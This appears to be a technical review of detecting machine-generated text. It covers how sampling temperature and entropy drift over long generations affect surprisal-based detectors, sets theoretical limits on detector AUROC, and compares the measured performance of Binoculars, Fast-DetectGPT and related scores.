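In their worst case, a model writes perfectly except for a one in 1,000 chance at each token of switching permanently to random words. Its log loss on real text is at most about 0.001 per token above the minimum, because real text never contains the switch. Yet after 1,000 tokens, 63% of its texts have turned into random words. Log loss on real text barely rises when a model gives a little probability to nonsense, but a long enough sample will almost certainly contain some.

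### Measurements on models of up to 72 billion parameters

Cao and his co-authors tested whether larger models drift less. They used base models with about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, from four families released in 2023 and 2024: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens at T = 1. The test used 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

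Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one position to the next. Entropy on the models' own text started close to the log loss and then rose steadily. It rose at similar rates in small and large models for the two kinds of prose.

The team summarised the effect of size with a scaling exponent. If the exponent is b, a model ten times larger has 10^b times the calibration error. The exponent was around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, with differences between older and newer families:

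| Text | Models | Exponent | Error left in a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | All | −0.05 | 89% |
| Prose | Llama 2, Pythia | 0.0 | 100% |
| Prose | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | 74% |
| Code | All | −0.3 | 50% |
| Code | Llama 2, Pythia | −0.2 | 63% |
| Code | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −0.35 | 45% |

A larger generator therefore doesn't make long prose samples at T = 1 much harder to detect by surprisal, though it does for code. The newer families improve faster with size. Cao and colleagues suspect that a late training stage on cleaner, less varied text explains this, but three of the four developers haven't published enough detail to check. If they are right, models released since then may drift less than these figures suggest.

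Individual texts also vary widely around the averages. The team sorted Qwen2.5-14B's excerpts by entropy. Those near the middle, at about 2.5 per token, read well. The lowest, below 1, were lists of storm names or passages apparently copied from Wikipedia. The highest, around 5 to 8, were incoherent. Ahmed and Singh plot similar paths for texts that begin with "The cat". Entropy falls below its typical range when the text becomes repetitive and rises above it when the text turns into gibberish.

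### How a rare token could derail a text

Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a deliberately simple model of derailment. The generator is trained on m tokens and picks words at random according to how often each occurred in training. It continues normally as long as every word in its context occurred at least twice in training. Once it produces a word that occurred only once, it switches to a derailed state with higher entropy and stays there.

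If the chance of a derailment is q per token, the chance that the text is still normal after t tokens is (1 − q)^t, or roughly 1 − qt when qt is small. With C for the extra entropy of the derailed state, the average entropy at step t is

H(t) ≈ H(0) + qtC

Suppose the chance of derailing at each token, q, is 0.0002, and derailing raises entropy by C = 3. After 50 tokens, 1% of texts have derailed and average entropy has risen by 0.03. After 1,000 tokens, 18% have derailed and average entropy has risen by 0.54. Total error over a text grows with the square of its length, as in the worst case from imitation learning.

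The effect of scale depends on how common rare words are. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of producing a word seen only once then shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. When α is 1, the exponent is zero and the chance stops shrinking, because additional training data introduces new rare words as fast as it repeats old ones.

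| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 |

The predictions are fairly close to the measured exponents, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as the paper acknowledges.

The explanation is also incomplete. People use rare words too, so if every rare word made the generator's later predictions worse, its log loss on human text would rise, but in the experiments it stayed level. The harmful tokens are more likely to be those that don't fit their context, which a human writer would avoid or go on to explain.

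The simple model also leaves out recovery. If a derailed text has a 1% chance per token of returning to normal, and the other numbers are unchanged, the derailed share levels off at about 2% within a few hundred tokens and average entropy rises by only 0.06. Average entropy can therefore still rise when texts recover, and the size of the rise depends on how often they derail compared with how often they recover. A higher temperature makes derailments more frequent and probably makes recovery harder.

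### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss. In the largest models that Cao and colleagues tested, entropy fell below log loss, so the tuned models' long texts are too predictable instead of too surprising. Llama 3 was an exception because tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, but the researchers suspect faulty tokeniser settings. The effect of size also varied between model families.

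Lowering a base model's temperature had a similar effect. The calibration error reached zero at about the same temperature, below 1, for models of all sizes.

If a tuned model's entropy is too low at T = 1, increasing the temperature should raise the average surprisal of its text to that of real text, and then above it. At the temperature above 1 where the two match, a detector that used only average surprisal would not be able to distinguish them. The experiment did not test temperatures above 1, so this is a prediction.

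It may also be possible to stop the drift without making the text less varied:

- Braverman and colleagues adjusted each candidate token's probability according to the entropy of the prediction that would follow it. This lowered the perplexity of one older model's long generations by almost 20 points.
- Cao and colleagues proved that a similar adjustment, looking at all the text still to come, can calibrate a model without raising its log loss. It would need a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, so it isn't practical.
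- Ahmed and Singh built a faster method that estimates the entropy of the text to come for only a few candidate tokens at each step.

A detector that relied on rising surprisal would have less to work with if the generator used one of these methods.

### Falling, flat and rising entropy

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, plotted entropy by position for Llama-3.1-70B, a base model, using 20 continuations of web text at each of several temperatures. Entropy fell along the continuation at low temperatures, stayed roughly flat at T = 1 and rose at high temperatures.

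They also measured how one token affects the next prediction, by adding tokens of different ranks to the same passage. If H is the entropy before a token, S is that token's surprisal and ΔH is the resulting change in entropy, then approximately

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

where a is positive. For the base model, β was close to zero. At T = 1, sampled tokens are on average exactly as surprising as expected, so the curve is flat. At low temperatures they are less surprising, so entropy falls, and at high temperatures they are more surprising, so it rises.

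In the four-token example from the first section, sampling at T = 2 made the average surprisal 15% higher than the entropy. If a were 0.1, entropy would grow by 1.5% per token and double in under 50 tokens, provided nothing counteracted the growth. The true growth is probably slower, since the formula describes a single step.

With the chat format, the instruction-tuned version had a strongly negative β, so its entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. This could partly offset a raised temperature and may help explain why some post-trained models tolerate one. But G. and Lindsey measured this only at the start of an answer. The section on activations covers how models respond to their own text in general.

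The flat curve at T = 1 seems to contradict the steady rise that Cao and colleagues found. Size is unlikely to be the reason, since they also tested a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Several other differences could explain it:

- **Number of texts.** Entropy varies a lot from token to token. If its standard deviation at a given position is 1.5, the average of 20 texts has a standard error of 0.34, which would hide a small rise. With 5,000 texts it is 0.02. Rare derailments may also be missing altogether. With the derailment rate used above, there is a 45% chance that 20 continuations of 200 tokens include none, whereas 5,000 would include about 200.
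- **Length.** A rise that reaches half a unit after 1,000 tokens amounts to only about 0.05 after 100.
- **Data.** General web pages are less uniform than Wikipedia articles or stories, so an odd token may disturb the model's predictions less.
- **Method.** Cao and colleagues sampled from the full models but computed the probabilities with compressed versions. The mismatch adds a little surprisal to the sampled text, although it doesn't obviously explain why the gap widens with length.

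The larger experiment is better evidence for long texts, and the earlier rise in GPT-2 supports it. The formula is still useful for predicting the direction of drift at other temperatures. Cao and colleagues did not test temperatures above 1, and 20 continuations are too few to show how fast entropy rises at those temperatures.

### Short and long suffixes

The derailment model gives a rough idea of how much compounding helps a detector. If a detector always identifies derailed texts and does no better than chance on the others, its AUROC is the derailed share plus half of the rest. The second row of the table multiplies the derailment rate by seven, the factor by which the tail's share grew between T = 1 and T = 1.2 in the tail example.

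| Chance of derailing per token | AUROC at 50 tokens | AUROC at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.505 | 0.59 |
| 0.0014 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The rates are invented, and the table ignores the surprisal of the stray tokens themselves.

In suffixes of up to about 50 tokens, compounding adds very little drift. In a base model at T = 1, entropy is still close to the log loss, so average surprisal hardly separates sampled text from real text. To that extent, the claim that continuations are hard to detect holds. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common from the first draw, even without drift. Whether a detector can detect the change depends on how many such tokens the text contains, which the next section covers.

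**In suffixes of several hundred tokens or more**, samples from a base model are on average more surprising than real text even at T = 1, but much of that difference may come from a minority of derailed texts. Most of the others could remain hard to detect. Above T = 1, the drift should be faster and affect more texts.

Later tokens are more informative when the gap grows with length. If it grows linearly, the average over the whole suffix is only half the gap at the end. Scoring just the last quarter raises the average gap by 75% but doubles the random variation, because it uses only a quarter as many tokens. Weighting each token by its position works better. If the tokens vary independently, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 15% over a plain average.

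With a large instruction-tuned model, a long suffix sampled at T = 1 may be less surprising than real text, so low surprisal, rather than high, would suggest that the model wrote it. Plotting surprisal against position for a few hundred real and sampled continuations shows which direction applies. A difference at the first few tokens is the direct effect of the sampling settings, and any widening after that is drift.

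## How many tokens any detector needs

The amount of evidence in a text depends on the number of tokens and on how much the author and the generator differ in the probabilities they assign to possible continuations. This limits any detector, whether it is a surprisal score, a classifier trained on activations or a human reader.

### The best possible detector

Suppose we know, for every continuation x of a prefix, the probability H(x) that the source of the real documents produces x and the probability M(x) that the generator does. The likelihood-ratio test labels x as generated if M(x)/H(x) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more generated texts at the same false positive rate.

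Even this test makes mistakes when both sources can produce the same text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text can come from both. If real and generated texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows by adding up the overlap text by text. TV is also the largest possible amount by which a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses this property to study false accusations.

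In the four-token example from the first section, the TV between the probabilities at T = 1 and T = 2 is 0.13, so a detector that sees a single token must be wrong at least 43% of the time.

### A perfect model, and its temperature

A perfect model sampled at T = 1 would give every continuation the same probability as the source of the real documents does. The ratio would be 1 for every text and TV would be 0, so every detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 at any text length.

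"Perfect" here means matching the source of the test documents exactly. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist and a schoolchild in an exam write differently. So even a model that matched the whole web exactly could differ from the real continuations of one newspaper's articles, unless the prefix identified the newspaper.

Changing the temperature of a perfect model in either direction breaks the match. Below 1 it picks likely tokens too often, and above 1 too rarely. The only exceptions are positions where temperature has no effect, because one token is certain or all the possible tokens are equally likely. Someone who has the model can even compute the likelihood ratio. Each token adds this amount to its logarithm:

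(1 − 1/T) · surprisal − log Σ p(w)^(1/T)

Above T = 1, a more surprising token is therefore stronger evidence of a raised temperature.

As a model improves, its text at T = 1 becomes harder to distinguish from real text, but its text at T = 1.2 still differs from real text in a known way. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) describes detection as working only until models approximate human text closely enough, but this doesn't apply to text sampled at a raised temperature.

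One technical objection is that programs choose tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, so someone who knew its starting value could recognise even a perfect model's output. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) reply in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that without this value, any detector that runs in a reasonable time gains at most a negligible advantage.

### A ceiling on AUROC

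Sadasivan and colleagues also turned TV into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The true positive rate can't exceed 1 or the false positive rate plus TV. The curve therefore can't rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The part of the unit square above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

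An AUROC of 0.9 thus requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of generated texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions that reach the ceiling exactly, so no formula based on TV alone can be tighter. But for most pairs, even the best detector stays below the ceiling. In the four-token example, the ceiling is 0.62 and the likelihood-ratio test reaches 0.58. In general, this test touches the line at only one threshold, although Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) state in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that it reaches the ceiling for any pair of distributions.

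### From divergence per token to a number of tokens

Nobody can compute TV directly for long texts, because there are too many possible texts to add up. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to handle. It is the average logarithm of the ratio over real texts:

D = Σ H(x) · log( H(x) / M(x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The probability of a text, whether human or generated, can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, as *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over real contexts. This chain rule holds even when the tokens aren't independent.

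Pinsker's inequality, which the previous section used to limit calibration error, then gives a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

If the generator diverges from real text by 0.01 nats per token, the total divergence D after 10 tokens is 0.1, so the total variation distance (TV) is at most 0.22 and a detector's AUROC is at most 0.70. After 50 tokens, D is 0.5, and the upper bounds rise to 0.5 for TV and 0.875 for AUROC.

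| Tokens | TV at most | AUROC at most | AUROC of the best detector (estimate) | Caught at 1% false positives (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 200 | no limit | no limit | 0.92 | 37% |
| 500 | no limit | no limit | 0.99 | 80% |

The two estimates assume that every token contributes a little independent evidence, so that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly normally distributed. The estimates show how loose the ceilings are. A real detector may also do much worse than the estimates, because it doesn't know H and has to replace the likelihood ratio with another score. The last column shows that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor detection rate when false positives have to be rare.

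Pinsker's inequality gives no lower limit on the error rates once D reaches 2 nats, but some error is still unavoidable. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) shows that, for independent tokens, the false positive and false negative rates of any test add up to at least ½e^(−D). In the example, that is still 7% at 200 tokens.

The previous section's model, which sometimes switches to random words, provides a check on the bound. Its divergence reaches about 1 nat after 1,000 tokens, so TV can be at most 0.71. The true TV is about 0.63, the share of its texts that have switched by then.

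How high a temperature corresponds to 0.01 nats? For a perfect model with T close to 1, the divergence per token is approximately

½ · (1 − 1/T)² · V

where V is the variance of the surprisal of the tokens that the model might draw. If V averages 2.4, T = 1.1 gives about 0.01 nats. At T = 1.05 the divergence falls to about 0.003, so the same evidence takes almost four times as many tokens. A long tail of unlikely tokens makes the true divergence larger than this formula suggests. In the tail example from the section on making the test continuations, it is 0.055 nats at T = 1.1, so nine tokens there carry as much divergence as 50 in the table.

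### The reply: small differences add up

Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that reliable detection would become harder as models improve. Their formula implies this only if TV falls as models improve. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect detection to become harder. As the previous section noted, a lower log loss on real text means a lower divergence, and a detector's errors then fall more slowly as the text gets longer.

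The direct evidence is more limited. Sadasivan's team found that TV fell as model size grew, both for small networks trained on artificial sequences and for GPT-2 models when the whole vocabulary was merged into five groups of tokens. Merging tokens can hide differences between texts, so the GPT-2 result is only weak evidence about the full TV. The calibration measurements in the previous section also suggest slow progress on prose.

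Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but object that it assumes a fixed amount of evidence. If a detector receives n independent samples from the same source, the TV between the two sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The detector needs on the order of 1/TV² samples, where TV is the single-sample distance. With a TV of 0.1, no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.595 on one sample, but a few hundred samples are enough for about 0.9. Their theorem requires more samples when the samples depend on one another.

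They supported this with news articles from the XSum dataset and Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, with models continuing the first 50 tokens of each. Two of their results look too good:

- The estimated AUROC of the best detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six words. But they had only 500 passages of each kind per dataset, and in so little text most six-word sequences occur only once. Two sets of human passages might look almost as different.
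- A simple classifier improved from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a second text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. Something else may have helped, such as the same passage appearing in both training and test pairs.

Their finding that OpenAI's trained detectors improve with length, from around 0.5 to 0.9, doesn't have these problems.

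Sadasivan and colleagues answer that sentences in a document are correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, similarly distinguishes such cases from a chatbot, which anyone can prompt again. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that joining several short posts by one author also helps detection, even when they don't form a coherent text.

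As Schnell notes, the two positions are compatible. One is about a single text as the distributions move closer together, and the other is about gathering more evidence of a fixed difference. More text can never make the best detector worse, but it doesn't always bring the error to zero. If a generator wrote its first ten tokens oddly and the rest perfectly, reading past the tenth token wouldn't help the detector.

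Temperature is a favourable case for Chakraborty's side because the program applies it at every token. Each position where the model is uncertain adds some evidence, and the drift described in the previous section may add more. But a monitor that has to judge one 20-token suffix can't collect more tokens, so the limit for short texts still applies.

### Measured lengths

Radvand and colleagues measured how much text a detector needs in practice. They took 500 human texts each from XSum, SQuAD and WritingPrompts, a collection of stories from Reddit. Three models continued the first 30 tokens of each text at T = 1: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen (32 billion), and GPT-NeoX Erebus (20 billion), which was trained on stories and novels. The detector used the generating model to score each text, comparing the text's average surprisal with the model's entropy. The researchers varied the number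 of tokens after the prompt from 10 to 150.

AUROC came within two percentage points of its 150-token value by 75 tokens in all nine combinations of model and collection. The share of generated texts caught at a 1% false positive rate usually took 30 to 150 tokens to settle. News and stories needed about 20 to 30 tokens, and Wikipedia paragraphs 50 to 100, probably because the facts limit what can be written. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) had also found diminishing returns beyond about 75 to 100 tokens on SQuAD.

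These curves flattened at a high level, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00 on the full 300-token texts. By Sadasivan's formula, an AUROC of 0.97 requires a TV of at least 0.75, so these models were far from perfect at T = 1.

However, the results may not apply to untruncated sampling. Average log-probability alone reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more for Llama 3 on news and stories, apparently because the generated text was more predictable than the human text. In the earlier sections, base models sampled at T = 1 without truncation produced text that was less predictable than human text. Radvand and colleagues describe their sampling as unmodified, but post-training or truncation by the software's defaults would explain the difference.

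Other detectors need far more text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for any score that averages over tokens:

n = (1/ρ) · ( (z₁σ_H + z₂σ_M) / (μ_M − μ_H) )²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score per token for human (H) and machine (M) text, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable error rates. The factor ρ is below 1 when neighbouring tokens carry overlapping evidence. Halving the difference between the means quadruples the number of tokens needed. If the means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, catching 80% of generated texts with a 1% false positive rate requires 161 independent tokens, or 298 tokens if ρ is 0.54.

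Janga and Zhan tested three detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens that two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote about given topics. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the best detector, Binoculars, caught 11% of generated passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Average log-probability under GPT-2 caught 4% at 10 tokens and 36% at 200. Extrapolating from these results, log-probability would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, but this estimate is rough because no passage was longer than 200 tokens. The choice of scoring model may explain much of the gap between the two studies, since Janga and Zhan's detectors used models older than the generators, while Radvand's team used the generator itself.

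Neither study tested temperatures above T = 1. For a base model whose text is already too surprising at T = 1, a higher temperature should increase the divergence, so that a detector needs fewer tokens. For a post-trained model, a slightly higher temperature may first bring the text closer to real text, as predicted in the previous section, so that a detector needs more tokens than at T = 1.

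## Scoring by probability and uncertainty

The likelihood-ratio test requires the true probabilities of real text, which are unknown, so practical scores use a scoring model's probabilities instead. The detector runs this model over the text, reads its prediction at every position, and averages some quantity over the tokens. Most of these scores rely on the assumption that generators prefer likely tokens, which stops being true as the temperature rises.

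### The scores and their directions

In a text of n tokens, let Sᵢ be the surprisal of token i and Hᵢ the entropy of the scoring model's prediction for that token.

Mean surprisal is the simplest score:

(1/n) Σ Sᵢ

A low mean negative log-probability suggests that a machine wrote the text. Many papers use the mean log-probability instead, which has the opposite sign, so a high value suggests machine-written text.

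Mean log-rank uses the token's place rᵢ in the model's ranking, where the most likely token has rank 1:

(1/n) Σ log rᵢ

A low average log-rank again suggests machine text. The logarithm keeps one very unlikely token from dominating the average, since rank 40,000 counts as only 10.6. *DetectLLM* describes machine text as having a higher log-rank, but "higher" probably means nearer the top of the ranking.

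Mean entropy, (1/n) Σ Hᵢ, ignores which token appeared, and researchers disagree about whether it is higher or lower in machine text. Gehrmann's team expected it to be lower. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) more often found the opposite and so treated high entropy as the sign of a machine. This gave an average AUROC of 0.57 on news and on Wikipedia paragraphs but 0.38 on stories. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) computed the same score with an older model and got an average AUROC of only 0.27 on ChatGPT's text.

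Fast-DetectGPT compares each token's surprisal with the surprisal the model expected. If one model does all the scoring, the formula is

Σ (Hᵢ − Sᵢ) / √(Σ Vᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the variance of the surprisal under the model's prediction. A high value suggests a machine. A list of names is surprising whoever wrote it, and subtracting the surprisal from the entropy allows for that. In the general version, a second model proposes alternative tokens at each position, 10,000 by default, and the scoring model's log-probabilities for them supply the mean and variance.

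Binoculars makes a similar correction by division, using two models, q and r:

Σ −log q(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Σ r(w) · (−log q(w))

The numerator is the text's surprisal under q. The denominator is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal under q of tokens drawn from r. Its inner sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

The table shows all five scores in a simplified case, where every position has the four-token distribution from the first section (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125). For Binoculars, the second model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05.

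| Temperature | Mean surprisal | Mean log-rank | Mean entropy | Fast-DetectGPT, 100 tokens | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 1.21 | +4.7 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 1.21 | +1.4 | 1.17 |
| 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 0.53 | 1.21 | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.0 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.21 | −3.0 | 1.43 |

Entropy stays constant here because the prediction never changes. In real text, temperature affects entropy only through the tokens already written. The real and sampled continuations have the same entropy at the first token after the prefix, so an entropy score cannot distinguish them until their contexts diverge.

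### Why the scores reverse

Take a fixed context and write β for 1/T. The probability of token w at temperature T is then

p_T(w) = exp(−β S(w)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−β S(w))

The expected surprisal of the sampled token, still measured with the original probabilities, is the derivative of −log Z with respect to β. Differentiating again gives minus the variance of the surprisal. Since β changes with T at the rate −1/T², the two minus signs cancel:

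d/dT E_T[S] = Var_T(S) / T²

The variance is never negative, so the expected surprisal never falls as temperature rises. In the four-token example, the variance at T = 1 is 0.33, so raising T from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.03 to the expected surprisal.

Near T = 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token, which has the lowest surprisal of any token a human writer could choose. At a very high temperature it draws almost evenly from the whole vocabulary, and its text is far more surprising than ordinary writing. Expected surprisal rises steadily with temperature, so it matches the human average at only one temperature in between.

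At the crossing, average surprisal no longer separates the two kinds of text, so the AUROC should be near 0.5, although the spread of the scores may still differ. Sampled text is too predictable below the crossing and too surprising above it, where the score separates the texts again with its sign reversed.

The same derivation works for any other quantity f that depends on the token:

d/dT E_T[f] = Cov_T(f, S) / T²

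Log-rank and surprisal increase together, so their covariance is positive and log-rank also crosses once. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust for the context, but in a fixed context the adjustment doesn't depend on the temperature, so their scores cross too.

Average surprisal can rise abruptly with temperature when the vocabulary has a long tail. In the example with one likely token and 50,000 rare ones, it is 0.21 at T = 0.9, 0.74 at T = 1.0, 2.19 at T = 1.1 and 4.77 at T = 1.2.

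The derivation assumes a fixed context, but a real sampler generates its own, so a single crossing is not guaranteed. In the Llama data of Dubois and colleagues, however, perplexity rose with each increase in temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 1.3.

### Where the crossing lies

Mikhaylovskiy's temperature estimates for human text show where the crossing occurs when the context is human text. The estimates and the crossing come from the same equation, because logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant at each position, and that constant cancels.

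The estimates use 300 texts from each collection and a base model, Qwen3-14B:

| Human text | Estimated temperature | Standard deviation between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Poetry | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Film reviews | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Maths word problems | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| News | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| Jokes | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Whether a high or a low score indicates generated text can therefore depend on the genre. By these figures, text sampled at T = 1 would be too surprising for code but too predictable for news. Variation within a genre also matters. Film reviews mostly fall between 0.95 and 1.10, so a sample at T = 1.05 would not stand out.

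When a base model continues its own text, the crossing comes at a lower temperature. In the Llama data it is at about T = 0.92, estimated by interpolating between the logarithms of the average perplexities at T = 0.9 and T = 1.0. This rough estimate fits the evidence that a base model's text drifts towards higher surprisal even at T = 1. For a post-trained model whose text is too predictable at T = 1, the crossing should be above 1.

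The choice of scoring model can also move the crossing. Mikhaylovskiy found that smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model often overestimated the temperature of other models' text. The proposed reason is that these smaller models have narrower probability distributions, so they assign low probability to ordinary tokens. Base models estimated temperature slightly better overall, and Llama and Qwen models did best on text from their own family.

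### The results for Llama-3.2-3B

Dubois and colleagues gave both detectors favourable conditions, with the generator itself as the main scoring model and its instruction-tuned version as the second.

| Temperature | Binoculars AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| 1.2 | 0.006 | 0.261 |
| 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.167 |

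As predicted, both columns go from good separation through a crossing to separation in the wrong direction. The table has no row for T = 1, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, interpolating between the neighbouring values gives an estimated crossing near T = 0.99 for Binoculars and T = 1.05 for Fast-DetectGPT.

Top-k sampling with k = 1,000 is one of the closest settings to plain sampling among those without a raised temperature. Under it, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.636 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.756. Removing the remaining truncation would probably lower both scores, which is consistent with crossings near those estimates.

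Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT fail in different ways at T = 1.1. The value of 0.020 is a sign error, while 0.369 means that the human and generated scores overlap heavily (see the first section).

Adding a second threshold fixes the sign error. Developers can set both thresholds using only human texts. For example, they can flag the 0.5% with the lowest scores and the 0.5% with the highest, for a total false positive rate of 1%. The next table gives estimates of how many generated texts this would catch, assuming that human and generated scores follow normal distributions of equal width.

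| Detector and temperature | AUROC | Caught with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, T = 0.5 | 0.993 | 81% |
| Binoculars, T = 0.9 | 0.945 | 38% |
| Binoculars, T = 1.1 | 0.020 | 63% |
| Binoculars, T = 1.3 | 0.002 | 94% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, T = 0.9 | 0.873 | 17% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, T = 1.1 | 0.369 | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, T = 1.3 | 0.167 | 11% |

With only the usual lower threshold, Binoculars would catch almost nothing at T = 1.1. Adding the second threshold slightly lowers the detection rate at low temperatures, because each threshold can use only half of the permitted false positives. At T = 0.5, Binoculars catches 81% with both thresholds and would catch 87% with a single one.

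Dubois and colleagues proposed the second threshold after plotting the scores for text generated with a mild repetition penalty. With Binoculars, the AUROC was 0.071, and the machine texts' scores had shifted to the opposite side of the human texts' scores. With Fast-DetectGPT, it was 0.444, and the two groups' scores overlapped completely. The AUROCs at T = 1.1 are similar, so the distributions probably are too.

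It is less clear why Fast-DetectGPT separates the texts so weakly after its crossing. The researchers suggest that Binoculars handles rare words better because it computes the cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, while Fast-DetectGPT estimates it from samples. But the estimate would be accurate with many samples, and Bao and colleagues also give an exact formula. Fast-DetectGPT's division by the standard deviation may also matter, because it changes the weight of a surprising token.

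The reversal also occurs in detectors that don't use probabilities. DNA-GPT has a model rewrite the text and counts the word sequences that remain, assuming that more remain when a machine wrote the original. Dubois and colleagues set the rewriting temperature to 0.7 and measured an AUROC of 0.869 for text sampled at T = 0.5, 0.490 at T = 0.9, 0.169 at T = 1.1 and 0.009 at T = 1.3. The model presumably reproduced even less of the garbled high-temperature text than of human writing.

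### Entropy, perplexity and the mixture scorer

To find measurements that predict when the detectors fail, the same researchers correlated each candidate with AUROC across their sampling settings. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, while a rank correlation compares only their order.

| Measurement | Pearson, Binoculars | Pearson, Fast-DetectGPT | Rank, Binoculars | Rank, Fast-DetectGPT |
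|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| Perplexity | −0.46 | −0.61 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Divergence between the two scoring models | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.91 | −0.92 |
| Distance (TV) between original and altered probabilities | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

Perplexity is not the best predictor, as Dubois and colleagues conclude from the Pearson figures, but by rank correlation it does almost as well as entropy. Perplexity runs from about 3 to over 14,000 while AUROC stays between 0 and 1, so a straight line fits the relationship badly even though the order is nearly the same. Using the logarithm of perplexity would probably remove much of the difference.

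The distance in the last row hardly predicts the AUROC because it doesn't measure which way the probabilities change. Sampling at T = 0.5 and at T = 1.3 both change the probabilities a lot, but one gives an AUROC near 1 and the other an AUROC near 0.

The researchers attribute the failures to disagreement between the two scoring models on strange text, which the detectors treat as a sign of human writing. The correlations are compatible with this explanation but can't establish it. Entropy, perplexity and disagreement all rise with temperature, so each would correlate with AUROC even if only one of them affected detection.

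They also tried to cover every setting with one scorer by replacing the main model's probabilities at each token with an equal mixture of those from all 37 sampling settings. This helped slightly at almost every setting with no repetition penalty and a temperature of at most 1. At T = 1.1, the AUROC rose only from 0.020 to 0.034 for Binoculars and fell from 0.369 to 0.353 for Fast-DetectGPT.

By the usual direction of the scores, that is a failure. With the signs reversed, the results look different:

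| Temperature | Binoculars, reversed | With mixture | Fast-DetectGPT, reversed | With mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.631 | 0.647 |
| 1.2 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| 1.3 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.833 | 0.896 |

The mixture improved Fast-DetectGPT's separation above T = 1, but the direction of the separation was still wrong. Only three of the mixture's 37 settings had a temperature above 1, so tokens that are common at T = 1.3 remained unlikely under the mixture.

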